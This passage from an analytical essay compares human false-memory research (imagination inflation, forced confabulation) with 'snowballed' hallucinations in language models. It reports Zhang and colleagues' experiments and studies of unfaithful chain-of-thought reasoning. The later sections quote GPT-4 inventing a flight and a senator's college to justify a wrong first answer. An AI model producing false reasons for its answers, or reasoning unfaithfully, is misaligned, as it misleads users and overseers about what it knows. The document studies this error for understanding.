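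The reduction in false memories was statistically significant in both experiments, but a Bayesian analysis, which weighs the evidence for an effect against the evidence for none, supported it only in the first. The first experiment's figures also appear incomplete. The four types of answer (correct words, inferred words, other words and blanks) should account for all the sentences, but the reported averages add up to only 78% to 84%, whereas those in the second experiment add up correctly. The evidence that imagery improves memory for such sentences is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that it reduces false inferences is weaker.

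Maraver and colleagues suggest that imagery gives people more distinctive details to check during the memory test. Someone who pictured a fist striking an intact block can check whether she remembers any broken pieces. Someone who pictured every word on a list can reject "bread" because she doesn't recall picturing it. Psychologists call this kind of check the distinctiveness heuristic. The effort of picturing the scene may also make people pay more attention to why the sentence contains "hit" and not "broke".

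The researchers also point out that imagination inflation has appeared with personal events and actions, while the protective effect has appeared with verbal material. But the karate sentence also describes an action, so the kind of material can't be the whole explanation.

What people imagine and when they imagine it probably matter more. Participants who study the karate sentence picture what it describes during the session they are later asked to remember, so a detailed image supports a correct answer. Goff and Roediger's participants pictured the false event itself, in a different session from the one they were tested on, so a detailed image supported a wrong answer.

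Thomas and Bulevich's table offers some support for this. Younger adults tested after two weeks claimed to have performed only 4% of the actions they had imagined only at the first session, about the same as for actions that had not come up. Their errors increased when they imagined the actions at a later session. Older adults, however, claimed to have performed 14% of the actions they had imagined only at the first session, compared with 4% of new actions, so imagining during the original session can sometimes cause errors. In a direct test, people would read that the champion hit the block and, a day later, imagine him breaking it. If the content and timing of the image matter, false memories should increase.

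### Keeping the memory but giving up the belief

In *Creating nonbelieved memories for bizarre actions using an imagination inflation procedure*, Li, Wang and Otgaar (2020) tried to produce non-believed memories of simple actions. Participants performed or imagined ordinary actions, such as stirring water with a spoon, and bizarre ones, such as balancing the spoon on their nose. A day later they imagined some of these actions and some new ones. After a week they took a memory test. When a participant remembered performing an action, the experimenter told her that she had not.

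Some participants then stopped believing that they had performed the action but still recollected it. In general, the challenge weakened belief more readily than recollection. These non-believed memories were uncommon in the first of the two experiments, and in the second more people formed them about bizarre actions than about ordinary ones. The second result fits Scoboria and colleagues' finding that plausibility predicts belief much better than it predicts recollection. A participant told that she never balanced a spoon on her nose may easily accept this, even if she can still picture herself doing it.

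These participants discounted a memory only because an experimenter had contradicted it. The experimenter also contradicted correct memories, and some participants stopped believing in things they had really done. Their willingness to doubt a memory therefore doesn't show that they could tell which memories came from imagining.

*Can false denials turn fact into fiction?* (2022) describes an experiment in which thirty people repeatedly denied some actions they had performed and claimed to have performed others they had only imagined. Afterwards, none of them mistook an action they had denied for one they had only imagined. But the false claims led some of them to report at the final test that they had really performed the imagined actions.

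Imagining an action can by itself lead people to think that they performed it. Because the participants had also imagined the actions, the study can't establish that saying something false about oneself can turn it into a memory, a problem the researchers acknowledge. With 30 participants, the finding about denials is also only a first indication that people have difficulty talking themselves out of memories of real actions.

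### Imagination treated as perception

Philosophers usually hold that seeing something, such as rain, inclines a person to believe it is there, but that imagining it does not. Rivadulla-Duró (2025), in *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination*, calls this the Innocent View. On this view, imagination affects attitudes and behaviour only in special circumstances. People may be moved by fiction, deliberately use imagery to solve a problem (such as whether a sofa will fit through a door), or make a reality monitoring error, such as imagination inflation.

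Rivadulla-Duró argues that imagination influences people all the time, as a normal part of how the mind works. On her account, associative memory, which links things experienced together, treats mental images as if they were perceptions, even when people know they made the images up. They may not believe what they pictured, but their expectations and feelings can still shift in the same direction as if they had seen it.

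Rivadulla-Duró draws her evidence from several areas of psychology. People who are afraid of dogs can become less afraid by imagining encounters in which nothing bad happens, even though they know they have learned nothing new about real dogs. In a 1978 study by Carroll, voters who imagined Jimmy Carter winning the presidential election thought his victory more likely than voters who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. People who fantasise happily about success tend to put less effort into achieving it. She stresses that the people in these cases know they are imagining, so a failure of reality monitoring can't explain the effects.

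If Rivadulla-Duró is right, the familiarity explanation of imagination inflation becomes easier to accept. The participant who pictured the broken glass might know where the image came from and still have formed a link between herself and the accident, which later makes the accident seem more likely. This extends Rivadulla-Duró's account, since she classes imagination inflation as a monitoring error and sets it aside.

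One objection is that Rivadulla-Duró's examples have other explanations. A patient who pictures a dog until her fear subsides learns, correctly, that the fear subsides. A voter who imagines Carter winning may think of reasons why he could win, and those reasons alone could raise her estimate of his chances. It is also not always clear that people monitored their imaginings accurately. Rivadulla-Duró notes that the literature on imagining friendly contact with members of another social group reports no monitoring errors, but researchers who don't test for such errors are unlikely to find them.

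The experiments on actions limit how far the account could explain false claims. Younger adults who had imagined an action five times almost never claimed, two days later, to have performed it. If their associative memory treated the images as perceptions, they still had enough other information to answer correctly. The account is compatible with this, since it concerns associative memory and not every judgement people make. But to explain why false claims appeared after two weeks, it would need an addition, such as the loss of details about the source.

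### A by-product of useful abilities

In *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs*, Katherine Puddifoot and Lisa Bortolotti accept that false memories do harm, but argue that the mental processes that produce them also help people gain knowledge. It would therefore be wrong to treat such an error as a sign that someone's mind works badly.

In one example of the harm, a hypothetical person, Jei, pictured being left in a shopping mall as a child and came to believe, falsely, that it had happened. She is then likely to form further beliefs that fit the false one. She might conclude that the parent looking after her must have felt panicked and guilty. These further beliefs can be false even if each inference is reasonable given the one before.

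Puddifoot and Bortolotti trace the error to a combination of features. People use some of the same mental systems to remember the past and imagine the future. They also reconstruct past events rather than replay a recording, so they need source monitoring to tell a memory from something they imagined. The overlap and the reconstruction are useful, although they make confusion possible.

The argument is easiest to follow in a related case, the false memory of a word on a list. Puddifoot and Bortolotti describe a woman called Antonia, whose partner gives her a shopping list of butter, eggs, baking powder and flour. She leaves the list at work but remembers that it contained ingredients for a cake. This may lead her to recall sugar, which was not on the list. The false memory of sugar doesn't benefit her, but the habit of remembering the general meaning does, because it lets her remember what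 the shopping was for and work out what to buy after she has forgotten the exact words.

One objection to applying this argument to imagination inflation is that some errors that accompany a useful ability can be avoided. Thomas and Bulevich's advice reduced older adults' false claims from 46% to 31%, and nothing suggests that it made them worse at imagining or at reconstructing the past. At least some of the errors came from not checking available details. Puddifoot and Bortolotti could reply that people would waste time and effort if they checked every memory as carefully as a participant who has just heard a warning. That reply is plausible for trivial actions in a laboratory. It is less convincing when a mistake could send someone to prison, because checking then takes little time and effort compared with the harm it could prevent.

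## Inventing and explaining answers

In the experiments described so far, participants imagined things because an experimenter asked them to. A witness may also make up details when pressed for an answer, for example if a police officer asks what logo a carjacker had on his shirt and won't accept "I don't know". Psychologists call this forced fabrication or forced confabulation, and they have tested whether people later remember their inventions as things they saw. These human experiments are the closest to GPT-4's "No" about 10733, because a false answer comes first and can then affect what follows.

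Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza published the first such experiment in 1998. They showed children and college students a nine-minute clip from the film *Looking for Miracles*, which included a birthday celebration, a boat trip and a quarrel. An interviewer then asked them about the clip, and some of the questions concerned things it clearly did not show. One group had to answer every question and guess when in doubt, while the other was to answer only when certain. After a delay, participants said which details they remembered discussing in the interview and which they remembered seeing in the clip.

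Participants who had been made to guess later claimed to have seen some of the details they had invented, even though they had watched the clip shortly before guessing and had good reason to know they were making something up. The children, aged six to ten, did this more than the college students.

A failure of source monitoring could explain this. To name a logo, a witness may picture the shirt with the logo on it, and later mistake that picture for a memory of the crime.

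### How large the effect is

Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2023) combined the results of laboratory studies published up to January 2022 in *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect*. They found 19 suitable studies and obtained enough data from 12, with 1,387 participants. The average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.61. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had to guess would report more invented details than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

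But the average combines very different comparisons. Some studies compared details that a participant had invented with false details that came up only in the final test. Others compared people who had to guess with people who did not. In a third kind, the comparison group had made up answers voluntarily.

| Comparison | Number of effect sizes | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
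| All comparisons | 25 | 0.61 | 0.21 to 1.00 |
| Forced answers against control groups or control details | 16 | 0.87 | 0.55 to 1.20 |
| Forced answers against voluntary answers | 9 | −0.36 | −0.60 to −0.12 |
| Comparisons within the same people | 7 | 1.12 | 0.55 to 1.70 |
| Comparisons between different people | 18 | 0.32 | −0.06 to 0.70 |

Riesthuis and colleagues conclude that comparisons between different people (last row) gave no sign of the effect, but half of those 18 comparisons involve voluntary answers, where the effect ran the other way. These lower the average, although they don't test whether forced answers create more false memories than giving no answer. Without them, the average would probably be well above 0.32.

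However, the more relevant figure of 0.87 comes from only 308 people. It also leaves out the 1998 experiment, because the necessary statistics were unavailable. Riesthuis and colleagues found no sign that researchers had left failed experiments unpublished, but their estimate of the share of experiments that should have succeeded ranged from 27% to 99%, so the check could easily have missed unpublished failures. They call for a direct replication of the 1998 experiment, with the analysis registered in advance.

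### The question can mislead too

The question "What logo was on his shirt?" implies that there was a logo. If there wasn't, a witness who hears the question might later remember one, even if she never answered. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that misleading questions can have this effect. In a well-known example, people who saw a car stop at a stop sign were then asked a question that mentioned a yield sign, and some later reported seeing a yield sign.

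A 2014 experiment by Otgaar, Howe and colleagues helps separate the effect of being asked a question from the effect of answering it. Children aged 6 to 8, children aged 10 to 12, and adults watched a video. Some participants then had to answer every question about it, including questions about things that had not happened. Others heard the same questions but could decline to answer. Being forced to answer increased false memories in the youngest children, but the researchers did not find this effect in the older children or the adults.

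Riesthuis and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that people later gave more answers to unanswerable questions they had heard before than to new ones, even if they had been free to decline the first time. Shapiro and Purdy found the same pattern in a 2005 study. Some of the large within-person effect (1.12 in the table) may therefore come from hearing the question. To measure the effect of inventing an answer, researchers need a control group that hears the same question without having to answer it.

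### Answers that people volunteer

Kathy Pezdek and colleagues showed people a video of a carjacking and asked them about details, including a logo that didn't exist. Some participants had to answer, while others could say "I don't know". When the researchers asked again after a delay, everyone could say "I don't know". People who had volunteered an invented answer the first time were more likely to repeat it than people who had been forced to invent one.

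The comparison doesn't establish that people discount answers they were forced to give, though that is one possible explanation. A witness who remembers having to guess has a reason to distrust her guess. But the analysis left out people in the voluntary group who had said "I don't know", since they had no invented answer to repeat. Those who remained probably included many who already believed, wrongly, that they had seen a logo. The forced group still included people who had no idea and guessed only because they had to. Volunteers might therefore repeat their answers more often even if being forced had no effect on anyone's memory.

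### Self-made and supplied falsehoods

If people can recognise their own inventions, a false detail from an interviewer should distort their memory more than one they made up. Pezdek, Lam and Sperry (2009) found this difference in *Forced confabulation more strongly influences event memory if suggestions are other-generated than self-generated*.

Whether people form more false memories from their own inventions or from an interviewer's suggestions depends on how researchers test memory. *Forced fabrication versus interviewer suggestions* (Ackil and Zaragoza, 2011) compared the two after one or two weeks, with and without a warning before the test. Some participants had openly resisted inventing an answer before they gave in, for instance by objecting that they hadn't seen any such thing. When these participants received a warning and then had to identify the source of each detail, the interviewer's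 suggestions produced more false memories than their own inventions. When they instead described the events in their own words, the inventions they had resisted appeared more often than the interviewer's suggestions, even after a warning.

The reversal makes sense if producing an answer both leaves traces of effort and makes the answer easier to remember. Garrison and colleagues found the memory benefit with word pairs. When a test asks about an answer's source, the traces of effort help people identify it as their own. Someone telling a story in her own words has to bring the details to mind herself, so she is more likely to recall the ones she produced. She may also be concentrating on what happened next rather than on where each detail came from. This explanation is an inference from other memory experiments, and other differences between the two tests could matter.

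Objecting to a question gives a witness only limited protection. If a lawyer asks where a detail she made up came from, she might correctly reject it, yet still include it when a police officer asks her to describe the crime.

### Inventing a whole event

In a 2008 study, Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza asked whether people would also remember entire events they had invented. Participants watched a video in which a camp counsellor stands up to make an announcement, loses her balance and knocks food off a table as she falls. The camp leader then scolds her. An interviewer falsely told some participants that a prank had caused the fall and made them describe the prank, including who did it and how.

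After one week, the researchers asked participants whether they recognised various events from the video. They first warned some participants that the interview had included questions about things that never happened. Among those warned, people who had invented a prank were not significantly more likely to accept it than the control group. After eight weeks, however, people who had invented a prank often included it when they described the video in their own words. This happened whether or not they had been warned, and even among people who had rejected the prank seven weeks earlier.

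Knowing earlier that something was false did not always protect people later. Perhaps they forgot the details of the interview but remembered the story of the prank. Thomas and Bulevich's younger participants likewise made more false claims after the longer delay.

The prank study also used two different kinds of test, first a recognition test and then a request for a free account. The first test may have strengthened the invention by making participants think about it again. In 2013 Chrobak and Zaragoza found false memories of invented events after six weeks with both types of test, so the change of test is less likely to explain the result.

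The two researchers also proposed that people are more likely to adopt an invention as a memory when it explains something they really saw. A prank, for example, would explain the counsellor's fall. Each time a participant remembers the fall and explains it by the prank, the prank may seem more like part of the video. Jei, in Puddifoot and Bortolotti's example, drew false conclusions from a false memory, whereas people in the camp experiment started with a real accident and came to accept a false cause.

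An invented detail doesn't have to explain anything to become a false memory, since people sometimes remember details like a logo on a shirt, which explains nothing. But an explanatory role could help people remember something as elaborate as a prank as real. A prank should take more mental effort to invent than a logo, and so be easier to recognise as an invention. Riesthuis and colleagues had expected weaker effects for whole events than for details for this reason, but they could calculate only three effect sizes for whole events, too few to compare the two.

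### When an interviewer confirms the answer

An interviewer's reaction to a guess can make people more likely to believe it. In experiments that Zaragoza and colleagues published in 2001, the interviewer either told participants that their forced answers were correct or gave a neutral "O.K." A week later, participants had more false memories of the confirmed details and were more confident in these memories. The effect could still appear after one or two months. In a 2007 study, Hanba and Zaragoza found that people also repeated confirmed inventions more often, produced them faster and expressed fewer doubts about them.

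It's partly reasonable for confirmation to raise confidence. An interviewer who asks detailed questions about a film presumably knows what happens in it, so hearing the interviewer say "that's right" seems to be new evidence. A participant who imagines breaking a window gets no such evidence. If confirmation worked only because people trusted the interviewer, it should lose its effect once they learn the interview was misleading.

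Rich and colleagues tested this with invented events that served as causes, like the prank. In their first experiment, confirmation led people to include more of these events when they described, a week later, what they had witnessed. In the second, the researchers warned participants about the misleading interview before they gave their accounts, and confirmation still increased false recall. These participants recalled fewer false events overall than those in the first experiment, but the two groups were different people, so it isn't certain that the warning caused the difference.

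Trust in the interviewer at the time of the test therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. Zaragoza and colleagues suggested that confirmation makes people think back over their answer and fit it into what they remember. The warning would then come too late to undo what they had already added. This is plausible, but the size of the effect remains uncertain, because Riesthuis and colleagues could calculate an effect size from only one of the five experiments they found on confirmation.

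### Explaining and restating childhood events

Someone who answers an unanswerable question has to think about an event, put it into words and perhaps picture it. It is hard to tell from these experiments which activity matters. Stefanie Sharman, Maryanne Garry and their colleagues studied this using childhood events and confidence ratings like those in the original imagination inflation study.

In 2005 Sharman, Manning and Garry asked people to explain how childhood events could have happened to them. Someone might explain a broken window by saying that she often ran around indoors. People became more confident that the events they explained had happened, although nobody had told them to picture them.

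The year before, Sharman, Garry and Beuke had compared imagining events with paraphrasing descriptions of them. Paraphrasing requires thinking about an event, but not inventing a scene or explaining why it might have happened. People became more confident that the events had happened after paraphrasing as well as after imagining.

This comparison addresses a weakness in the standard experiment. Nothing in the second session makes participants think about the control events, so part of the extra rise for imagined events could come from just thinking about those events rather than imagining them.

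If paraphrasing an event is enough to raise people's confidence that it happened, imagination inflation doesn't require imagery. The familiarity explanation predicts this, but a failure of reality monitoring can't easily explain it, because paraphrasing need not produce mental images that a participant could mistake for a memory.

Many people will picture an accident while they reword a description of it, even if nobody asks them to. The experiments are therefore more direct evidence that imagination inflation doesn't require an instruction to imagine than that it doesn't require imagery. To rule out imagery, researchers would have to prevent it or measure how much occurred.

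Explaining how an event could have happened may make a person more confident that it did, because she finds her own reasons convincing. But she also has to restate the event, and restating can raise confidence by itself. Comparing explaining with paraphrasing for the same events would show whether the reasons raise confidence any further.

Picturing an event may still matter more for recollection than for belief. Restating the event could be enough to raise confidence that it happened, while picturing it supplies details for a false recollection.

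The paraphrasing result suggests that language models could show a similar effect even if they don't picture events, because they restate and explain their answers in words. The relevant test is whether giving a false answer makes a model more likely to produce false reasons for it.

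## A wrong first answer and the false reasons that follow it

Zhang and colleagues studied how language models defend wrong answers. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in April and May 2023, and also LLaMA2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta. Newer models have long since replaced all three, so the error rates are out of date. But few later studies have compared so simply what a model writes in support of a wrong answer with how the same model judges that support when asked about it separately.

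### Three sets of questions

The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. In the first set, the question is whether a number is prime, and the numbers are all primes chosen at random between 1,000 and 20,000. In the second, the question is whether any US senator ever represented a certain state and studied at a certain college. The researchers paired every state with colleges from a short list and removed the pairs for which such a senator existed. In the third, the question comes with a list of 12 one-way flights between cities named by letters, and is whether a series of these flights leads from one city to another, which it never does.

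The right answer is therefore "Yes" to every question about primes and "No" to every other question. Zhang and colleagues chose this design because a wrong answer then calls for a specific claim they could check. An answer that a number isn't prime should include the number's factors, and an answer that there was such a senator should include his name. If the researchers had included numbers that aren't prime, a wrong "Yes" would not have called for such a specific claim.

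The drawback is that the error rates depend on whether a model generally leans towards "Yes" or "No". For example, a program that always printed "No" would get every question about primes wrong and every question about senators right.

### From "Yes" to an invented flight

In one of the transcripts, GPT-4 received a list of flights from G to B, H to K, L to M, F to H, G to J, B to I, L to A, H to N, B to D and J to C. The question was whether a series of flights goes from F to I. None does, because the only flight from F goes to H, the only flights from H go to K and N, and no flights leave K or N.

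GPT-4 began with "Yes", said that there was a series of flights from F to I, and gave the route: F to H, H to K, K to G, G to B, B to I. All of these flights are on the list except K to G, which connects the cities a traveller can reach from F with the cities that lead to I. If the "Yes" were true, a flight like this would have to exist. The invented flight fills a gap in the explanation, as the prank did for people who had seen the camp counsellor fall.

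The researchers then opened a new session, supplied the list again and asked whether K to G was a valid flight. GPT-4 answered that there was no direct flight from K to G.

A transcript about senators has a similar pattern. GPT-4 wrote that New Hampshire had once had a senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and it named John P. Hale, who did represent the state. It wrote that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College in 1827 and later attended the University of Pennsylvania Law School. In a new session, GPT-4 answered that Hale's alma mater was Bowdoin, not the University of Pennsylvania.

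### How often the models were wrong

The table gives the percentage of questions that each model got wrong. The last two rows come from a rerun, because OpenAI had updated its models since the first run.

| Model | Flights | Primes | Senators |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 82.0 | 67.8 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 88.4 | 74.8 | 87.0 |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 97.4 | 49.6 | 53.0 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2024) | 97.0 | 94.6 | 74.2 |
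| GPT-4 (March 2024) | 76.2 | 98.8 | 52.6 |

Tossing a coin would give an error rate of about 50%, so most of these models did worse than chance. In March 2024, GPT-4 called nearly every prime number composite. Among the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, only about 28% are prime, so "No" is the better guess for anyone who can't do the calculation. Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which can turn even a slight preference for "No" into a "No" every time. The high error rates are a sign that the models answered before doing the calculation, but they are poor evidence of how well the models could do it.

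In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models all 1,500 questions and told them to answer yes or no before justifying the answer. On a hallucination scale where 1 is the worst score, GPT-4 scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B 0.87, while RedPajama 3B, a far smaller model, scored 0.39. RedPajama is unlikely to have been better at arithmetic or to have known more about senators. All the questions in a set have the same right answer, so the ranking probably reflects whether each model tends to say yes or no.

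Ravichander and colleagues also looked for the source of the false claims about senators' colleges. They found that C4, a public collection of web text that resembles what developers train models on, commonly included a Wikipedia article with the correct college. Missing information therefore can't explain all the wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion by questioning the models.

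### Asking about the false claim separately

After each wrong answer, Zhang and colleagues took the false claim from the explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session. If GPT-4 had written that 9791 factors into 13 × 751, they asked whether 9791 is divisible by 13 and then by 751. For senators, they asked whether the person had represented the state and whether he had attended the college. They counted a claim as a snowballed hallucination only if the model rejected it in the new session. They didn't count GPT-4's claim that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College. In the new session, GPT-4 affirmed the claim and added that he graduated in 1917, so it apparently couldn't identify the claim as false.

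The next table shows the percentage of wrong answers for which the model rejected its own supporting claim.

| Model | Flights | Primes | Senators | Reported average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 97 | 37 | 64 | 67 |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 93 | 74 | 87 |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 97 | 87 | 97 | 94 |

The averages give each set equal weight. (For GPT-3.5 and senators, the paper prints 68.6%, but its counts, 98 out of 153, give 64%, which would lower the average to 66%.) GPT-3.5 rejected nearly all of its invented flights but only about a third of its false factorisations, a large difference that the average doesn't show. The factorisations it didn't reject could be ordinary arithmetic mistakes, which it might have made whatever its first word had been.

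On their conference poster, Zhang and colleagues conclude from the high recognition rates that the models had the knowledge needed to notice the false claims. This is hard to dispute for the flights, because the full list was in the context both times. In general, though, the check has two weaknesses.

The correct answer when checking a false claim is always "No", and Zhang and colleagues report no comparable results for true claims, so a model that answered "No" to every check would seem to recognise all its errors. This matters most for the primes, where "No" is both the wrong answer to the original question and the right answer to the check. In the March 2024 rerun, GPT-4 called 98.8% of the primes composite and rejected 96.8% of the factorisations it had offered. A habit of answering "No" to questions about numbers could produce both figures. The wording of a question can sway models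 in this way. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that putting questions in yes/no form significantly changed models' answers across several tasks and in English, German and Polish.

The flights and senators are better evidence, because there the model first said "Yes" and then rejected its own support. Hale's case even includes a small control. GPT-4 confirmed that he had represented New Hampshire, which is true, and denied that he had studied at the University of Pennsylvania. To rule out a general leaning towards "No", the researchers could have mixed in true claims throughout, for example by asking whether 9763 is divisible by 13. (It is 13 × 751.)

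The check also invites doubt, because asking whether K to G is a valid flight suggests that it may not be. The researchers have already picked out the faulty step in the route. Nobody asked GPT-4 such a question while it was writing the route. The check shows that a model can reject a false claim when someone points to it, but not whether the model would find the claim by itself in a page of its own text.

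A new session also removes the false answer from the model's context, so GPT-4's earlier "Yes" about the flights had no influence there. People can't clear a false answer from memory this way. In the camp experiment, some participants rejected the prank after one week but included it in their accounts seven weeks later.

### Did the wrong answer cause the false claim?

A snowballed hallucination is by definition one that the model would not otherwise have produced, so a false factorisation that follows a false "No" doesn't automatically count as one. A prime number has no factors except 1 and itself, so any factorisation that the model offers in support of "No" has to be false. The model could instead take the answer back, but GPT-4 rarely did.

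The separate check shows that the model rejects the false statement in a different setting, which only indirectly supports the claim that the wrong answer led the model to make that statement. To test this directly, researchers would change the answer, keep everything else the same, and see whether the reasons change.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines questions on which a model has settled on an answer before it writes out any reasoning. The researchers used a technique called steering, which alters the model's internal activity, to push it towards the wrong answer. In its written reasoning, the model then sometimes stated false premises that supported the wrong answer, and sometimes stated true premises from which the conclusion didn't follow. So settling on an answer can produce false reasons for it. However, the experiment changed the model's internal state, so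 it doesn't measure how much a written "No" adds.

### Why the first word is a guess

Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to a combination of two causes. The first is that models tend to answer before they reason. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's responses and 98.40% of GPT-3.5's, and in the rest the model often gave an answer within a few words. People also usually say yes or no before explaining, and the researchers suggest that models reflect this format.

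The second is that some questions take more sequential steps than a model can perform before its first word. To produce one token, a model passes its context through a fixed number of layers, which is called a forward pass. Work within a layer can happen in parallel, but each layer needs the output of the one before it. Finding out whether a traveller can get from F to I means following flights one after another, and a large enough map will require more steps than the model has layers. When a model writes intermediate results, it gets another forward pass for every token and can build on what it has written.

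William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, in a single forward pass, a model that calculates with limited precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, those solvable in a fixed number of highly parallel steps. If some standard conjectures in complexity theory are true, finding routes and testing for primes lie outside this class.

The theorem applies only to questions above a certain level of difficulty, and it doesn't establish that a map with 12 flights or a five-digit number is hard enough. There are only about 2,100 primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so a large model could have memorised them all. The theorem also doesn't cover the senators, although a model that has to recall where each of a state's senators studied would presumably benefit from writing their names down. The limit on a single forward pass is a plausible cause of the wrong first words, but the experiments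 don't prove it was the cause in each set.

Together, the two causes explain how a guess becomes a premise. Write $q$ for the question, $a$ for the answer and $r$ for the reasons. A model that answers first produces its text with probability

$$p(a \mid q)\; p(r \mid q, a)$$

and a model that reasons first produces it with probability

$$p(r \mid q)\; p(a \mid q, r)$$

For an ideal calculator, the order of the answer and the reasons would make no difference, since both products are the probability of the same answer with the same reasons. But a language model that answers first has to compute $p(a \mid q)$ before it writes any reasons. If it can't work out the answer by then, the probability reflects something easier to compute, such as how often numbers of that size are prime. Once the software has picked "No", the model generates reasons conditioned on $a$ as if it were given, however close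 the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were.

*Thinking Out of Order* (2026) tests the effect of order by telling models to put either their reasoning or their answer first. With the answer first, the accuracy of Qwen, which writes from left to right like the models above, fell by up to about 67% of its original level, while LLaDA's fell by only 4%. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which starts with a set of blanks and can fill them in any order, so it can work on the reasoning before it settles on the answer printed above it. The two models differ in other ways, but the result fits the idea that accuracy falls because the model computes the answer before the reasoning, not because the answer appears first on the page.

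### Choosing the words differently

If the trouble starts with one badly chosen word, a different way of choosing words might help. Zhang and colleagues tried two.

They raised the temperature, a setting that makes less probable words more likely to appear. The model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

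At a temperature close to 0, the model is almost certain to choose the token with the highest score, and higher temperatures make the tokens' chances more even. The researchers compared temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 0.9. Average error rates stayed between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, between 58% and 61% for GPT-3.5, and between 66% and 71% for LLaMA2. This isn't surprising, because a higher temperature may change the model's guess but doesn't let it do more calculation before guessing.

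They also tried beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once and compares the probabilities of longer stretches of text. Suppose, again with invented figures, that "No" has a probability of 0.55 and its most likely explanation 0.2, while "Yes" has 0.45 and its most likely explanation 0.4. Greedy decoding picks "No". Beam search compares 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11 with 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 and picks "Yes". It could therefore drop a wrong first word if the explanation that follows is improbable.

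OpenAI didn't offer beam search, so the researchers tested it only on LLaMA2, tracking ten candidate answers at once. Errors on primes fell from 50% to 35%, but errors on senators rose from 53% to 73%, and the average over the three sets didn't change. Perhaps the primes improved because the explanation for "Yes" is a stock phrase (the number has no divisors except 1 and itself), whereas a false factorisation could use any of many pairs of numbers. But then "No" should have had a similar advantage for the senators. Beam search looks for probable text, and false explanations can be quite probable.

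### Reasoning before answering

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question helped far more, at least for the OpenAI models. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers without and with the added sentence.

| Model | Flights | Primes | Senators |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 82 → 28 | 68 → 0.4 | 31 → 0 |
| GPT-4 | 88 → 4 | 75 → 7 | 87 → 0 |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 97 → 87 | 50 → 73 | 53 → 40 |

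When GPT-4 was told to reason before answering, the number of false claims it made but could reject when asked about them separately fell from 1,086 to 55 across the 1,500 questions. This is good evidence that answering too early had caused most of these errors. LLaMA2 improved little and did worse on the prime-number questions, so being told to reason only helps a model that can reason well enough.

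The errors that remained often still snowballed. GPT-4 gave 58 wrong answers after reasoning step by step, and 55 of them relied on a false claim that it rejected in a new session. In one answer about flights, GPT-3.5 wrote that there were three options from city E, to N, B and C, but the flight to C didn't exist. The model then chose that flight as its next step. Zhang and colleagues think the miscount led to the invented flight. After writing "three", the model had to name a third city, much as it had to give a route after writing "Yes". The researchers also saw models reach the right answer through invalid steps, so the error rates don't include every false step.

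The added sentence worked less well on harder questions. The researchers made three more sets in which each question contained three problems, such as whether any of three numbers is not prime. Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 40% of the flight questions, 70% of the prime questions and 60% of the senator questions wrong. With three problems there are three chances to make a mistake, but that explains only a small part of the increase. If GPT-4 had failed on each flight problem 4.2% of the time, as it did on single ones, it would have got about 12% of the triple questions wrong. The same calculation gives 21% for primes and zero for senators. The researchers read the outputs and found that the models were again committing to an answer too early.

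(One number in the paper's printed example of a triple question, 2171, is 13 × 167. If the set itself contains such slips, the error rate for primes is slightly off.)

Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on text in which a writer makes a mistake and then corrects it. Training data contains few such examples because people usually remove their mistakes when they revise.

### Models that reason by default

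Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one, so they should avoid the early "Yes" or "No". There seems to be no published test of the three original question sets on such models. Studies with other questions suggest that these models can still commit early, because a model can favour an answer before writing it down.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 frontier models with pairs of opposite questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. The models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions and reasoning that supported it each time, in some cases changing a fact between the two. They consistently leaned towards "Yes" or "No" for particular kinds of question. Random errors in recalling facts could produce some of the contradictions but wouldn't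 explain this pattern.

*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) cut off the reasoning of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that handles images and text, at several points and measured which option it favoured. In 33.8% of its errors, the model had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint and never moved away from it. It settled later in the other two-thirds or so of its errors, so a premature choice can't explain most of them.

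*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) used a single question, whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. An open-weight model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. With its reasoning mode on, it still gave the wrong answer in 85% to 100% of runs, depending on the prompt. The researchers suspect that a prescribed format with an early "Action" slot commits the model to its mistake, because the model was wrong in all 20 runs with that format. But it was also wrong in 18 of 20 runs without it, so the evidence for the format's effect is weak. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), which uses the same problem, reports that the format is effective but stops working when the prompt demands the conclusion first.

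The car wash question requires no long calculation. The model presumably reacts to the short distance and overlooks the purpose of the trip, and more forward passes don't help if it uses them to defend walking. More reasoning also made little difference in *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models on the state of a simulated grid. GPT-5.5 made false statements in 4.8% of cases both without reasoning and with a high reasoning budget, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% to 8.1%. These rates are far below those of 2023, but the questions are different, so the drop is weak evidence of progress.

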